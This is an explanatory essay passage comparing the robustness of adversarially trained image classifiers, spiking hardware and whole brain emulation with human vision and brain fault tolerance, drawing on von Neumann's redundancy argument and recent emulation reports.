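Adversarial training might also make a network see more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator and a search program to make 1,008 pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. One might answer "lion" and the other "race car". For each picture, ten of the 60 participants chose between the two answers.

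Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed for it, which is about chance. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people about 86% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The experiment's design guaranteed part of this result. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each person, and the average over all four had to be 50%. But the individual scores did not have to be close to 50%. If one classifier had used the same categories as people, it could have scored about 86%, while the other three averaged about 38%.

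Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted attack did not agree with people any more often.

Adversarial training does not directly teach networks how to treat pictures that are very different from every training photograph, and these generated pictures were often strange. Geirhos and colleagues had also found that stronger adversarial training made networks worse at handling ordinary distortions such as rotation.

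The pictures came from a search for disagreement, so the results don't show how often the classifiers would differ from people in normal use. The search also targeted only the classifiers, and Reznik and colleagues point out that individual people might have similar blind spots, which researchers can't easily search for.

### Reliable brains from unreliable cells

Brains also tolerate faults in their parts. Neurons die throughout life, and the junctions between them often fail to pass on a signal, usually without any noticeable effect. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine made of unreliable parts could still be reliable.

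Suppose three units do the same calculation and the machine takes the majority answer. If each unit is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two units are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the final answer will be wrong about 1% of the time, however good the three units are. Von Neumann's design avoids relying on any single vote by sending each signal along a bundle of many wires and taking the value that most of them carry. After each step, many voters working in parallel reduce the number of wrong wires. In a bundle of 1,000 wires with a 1% error rate, about ten are wrong. If another 100 break, about 110 are wrong and the majority is still correct.

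Brains also spread information over many cells, so losing a few usually changes little. A faulty neuron can do only limited damage because it cannot fire more than about 1,000 times a second, whereas one flipped bit in a computer can make a number enormous. Von Neumann's argument shows how a brain could tolerate faulty cells, but it does not prove that brains use his arrangement.

Shared faults weaken the protection, as they did with Knight and Leveson's programs. If a shared cause makes all three units wrong once in 1,000 uses, the error rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%. Alcohol affects cells throughout the brain at once, and a stroke kills many neighbouring cells together. An adversarial image also pushes many parts of a network in the same direction, so spare units that respond the same way give little protection. Redundancy can therefore explain why brains survive the loss of cells,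 but it doesn't explain why people cope with strange pictures.

### Networks modelled on the visual cortex

Some researchers have copied parts of the brain's visual system. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a simulation of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, in front of ordinary image networks. They reported that this made the networks more robust to changes in the image. In 2023 Dapello and colleagues trained networks to match recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, and reported that the networks resisted attack better and gave more human-like answers.

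Veerabadran and colleagues also cite work in which feedback connections, which are common in the cortex, made networks more resistant to adversarial images. This fits the idea that feedback helps people when they have time to look at an image.

Other evidence suggests that brain-like structure is not the main source of robustness. The networks that caught up with people in 2021 did so mostly by training on more data. Convolutional networks resemble the visual cortex more closely than transformers do. Yet when Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare images altered to fool each type of network, the images designed to fool transformers influenced people more.

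Training data also affects which mistakes a network makes. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on sketches and measured an error consistency of 0.74 between two different types of network trained on the same photographs. It was 0.44 between two networks of the same type when one was trained on photographs and the other on images in the style of paintings. The difference was much smaller for silhouettes. A cortex-like network trained on ordinary photographs may therefore learn many of the same misleading cues as any other network.

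### Spiking hardware

In a neuromorphic chip, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a spike when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the total is 1.2. If an error reduces the total to 1.1, the neuron still fires and the error disappears. If the error reduces it to 0.95, the neuron doesn't fire. Spikes can therefore remove small errors, but they can also enlarge them when the total is close to the threshold.

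A spiking chip tolerates dead circuits only if its designers include enough spare ones. It also does not automatically protect against distribution shift, because a spiking network could still learn misleading cues, such as how darkly a tissue slide is stained. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) described current knowledge of how to build neuromorphic systems as very limited, so comparisons with ordinary networks at the scale of a general AI are still a long way off.

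### Whole brain emulation

The closest copy would be an emulation of an entire brain, an idea Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in a 2008 roadmap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the requirements as scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a working model, and running the model on a computer.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which reproduces a system's behaviour, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well but invent an answer about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An accurate emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. So in unfamiliar situations, an emulation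 might keep human abilities that an imitation would lack.

Researchers have mapped all the connections in the brains of adult fruit flies, and models based on these maps predict some of the activity involved in feeding and grooming. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. In a similar volume of human brain, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* did not expect whole brain emulation soon and thought it might arrive only after other forms of general AI, if at all.

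A map of connections does not show how strongly each one acts or how chemicals such as hormones change a neuron's behaviour, and most current models leave out much of this chemistry. Von Neumann's argument suggests that the omissions that matter most are those that shift many neurons in the same direction. If a model gets each neuron's firing threshold wrong by about 10%, at random, the error shrinks to about 0.1% when averaged over 10,000 neurons. If the model leaves out a chemical that raises every threshold by 10%, averaging does not reduce the error.

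An emulation would also need a large amount of software, and a bug in the code for one type of neuron could affect every neuron of that type. Silent data corruption is another risk, because a single defective circuit could affect many simulated neurons at once, though an error in just one might be harmless.

A brain emulation would also lose a protection that living people have, because an attacker with a copy could restart it repeatedly and try a million images on it, much as the Go attackers practised against a fixed copy of KataGo. Some brain-modelling software can already calculate gradients, which help researchers fit a model to data. An attacker could also use them to search for inputs that mislead the emulation, including any that would mislead the person it was copied from.

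### Checking an emulation

Researchers could test a brain emulation by comparing it with the original person, but they would have to collect the person's responses before mapping the brain, because mapping it in enough detail currently requires removing it and cutting it into very thin slices. They could record the person's answers and brain activity, build the emulation without some of the recordings, and check whether it reproduces the ones they left out.

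Those recordings would leave large gaps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with enough detail to distinguish single cells. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, and recordings typically last minutes or hours. A test based on such recordings could miss an error in the emulation's learning that changes its behaviour only after several months.

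Even if an emulation perfectly matched past recordings of a person, the hardest cases would remain unchecked. If it made a surprising decision in a situation the person had never faced, nobody could tell whether the person would have done the same. Friends could judge whether the decision seemed in character, but people sometimes surprise their friends, and an emulation could behave plausibly and still be wrong.

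Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field lacks standard criteria for judging brain emulations. They recommend testing emulations of worms, fish and flies first, and measuring both how well an emulation predicts normal activity and how it responds to controlled disturbances. For example, researchers could silence the same neurons in a living fly and in a model and compare the results. Success would show that the method can work for a small brain, but an emulation of a person would still need its own checks, because it could contain errors in memories and habits that no other brain shares.
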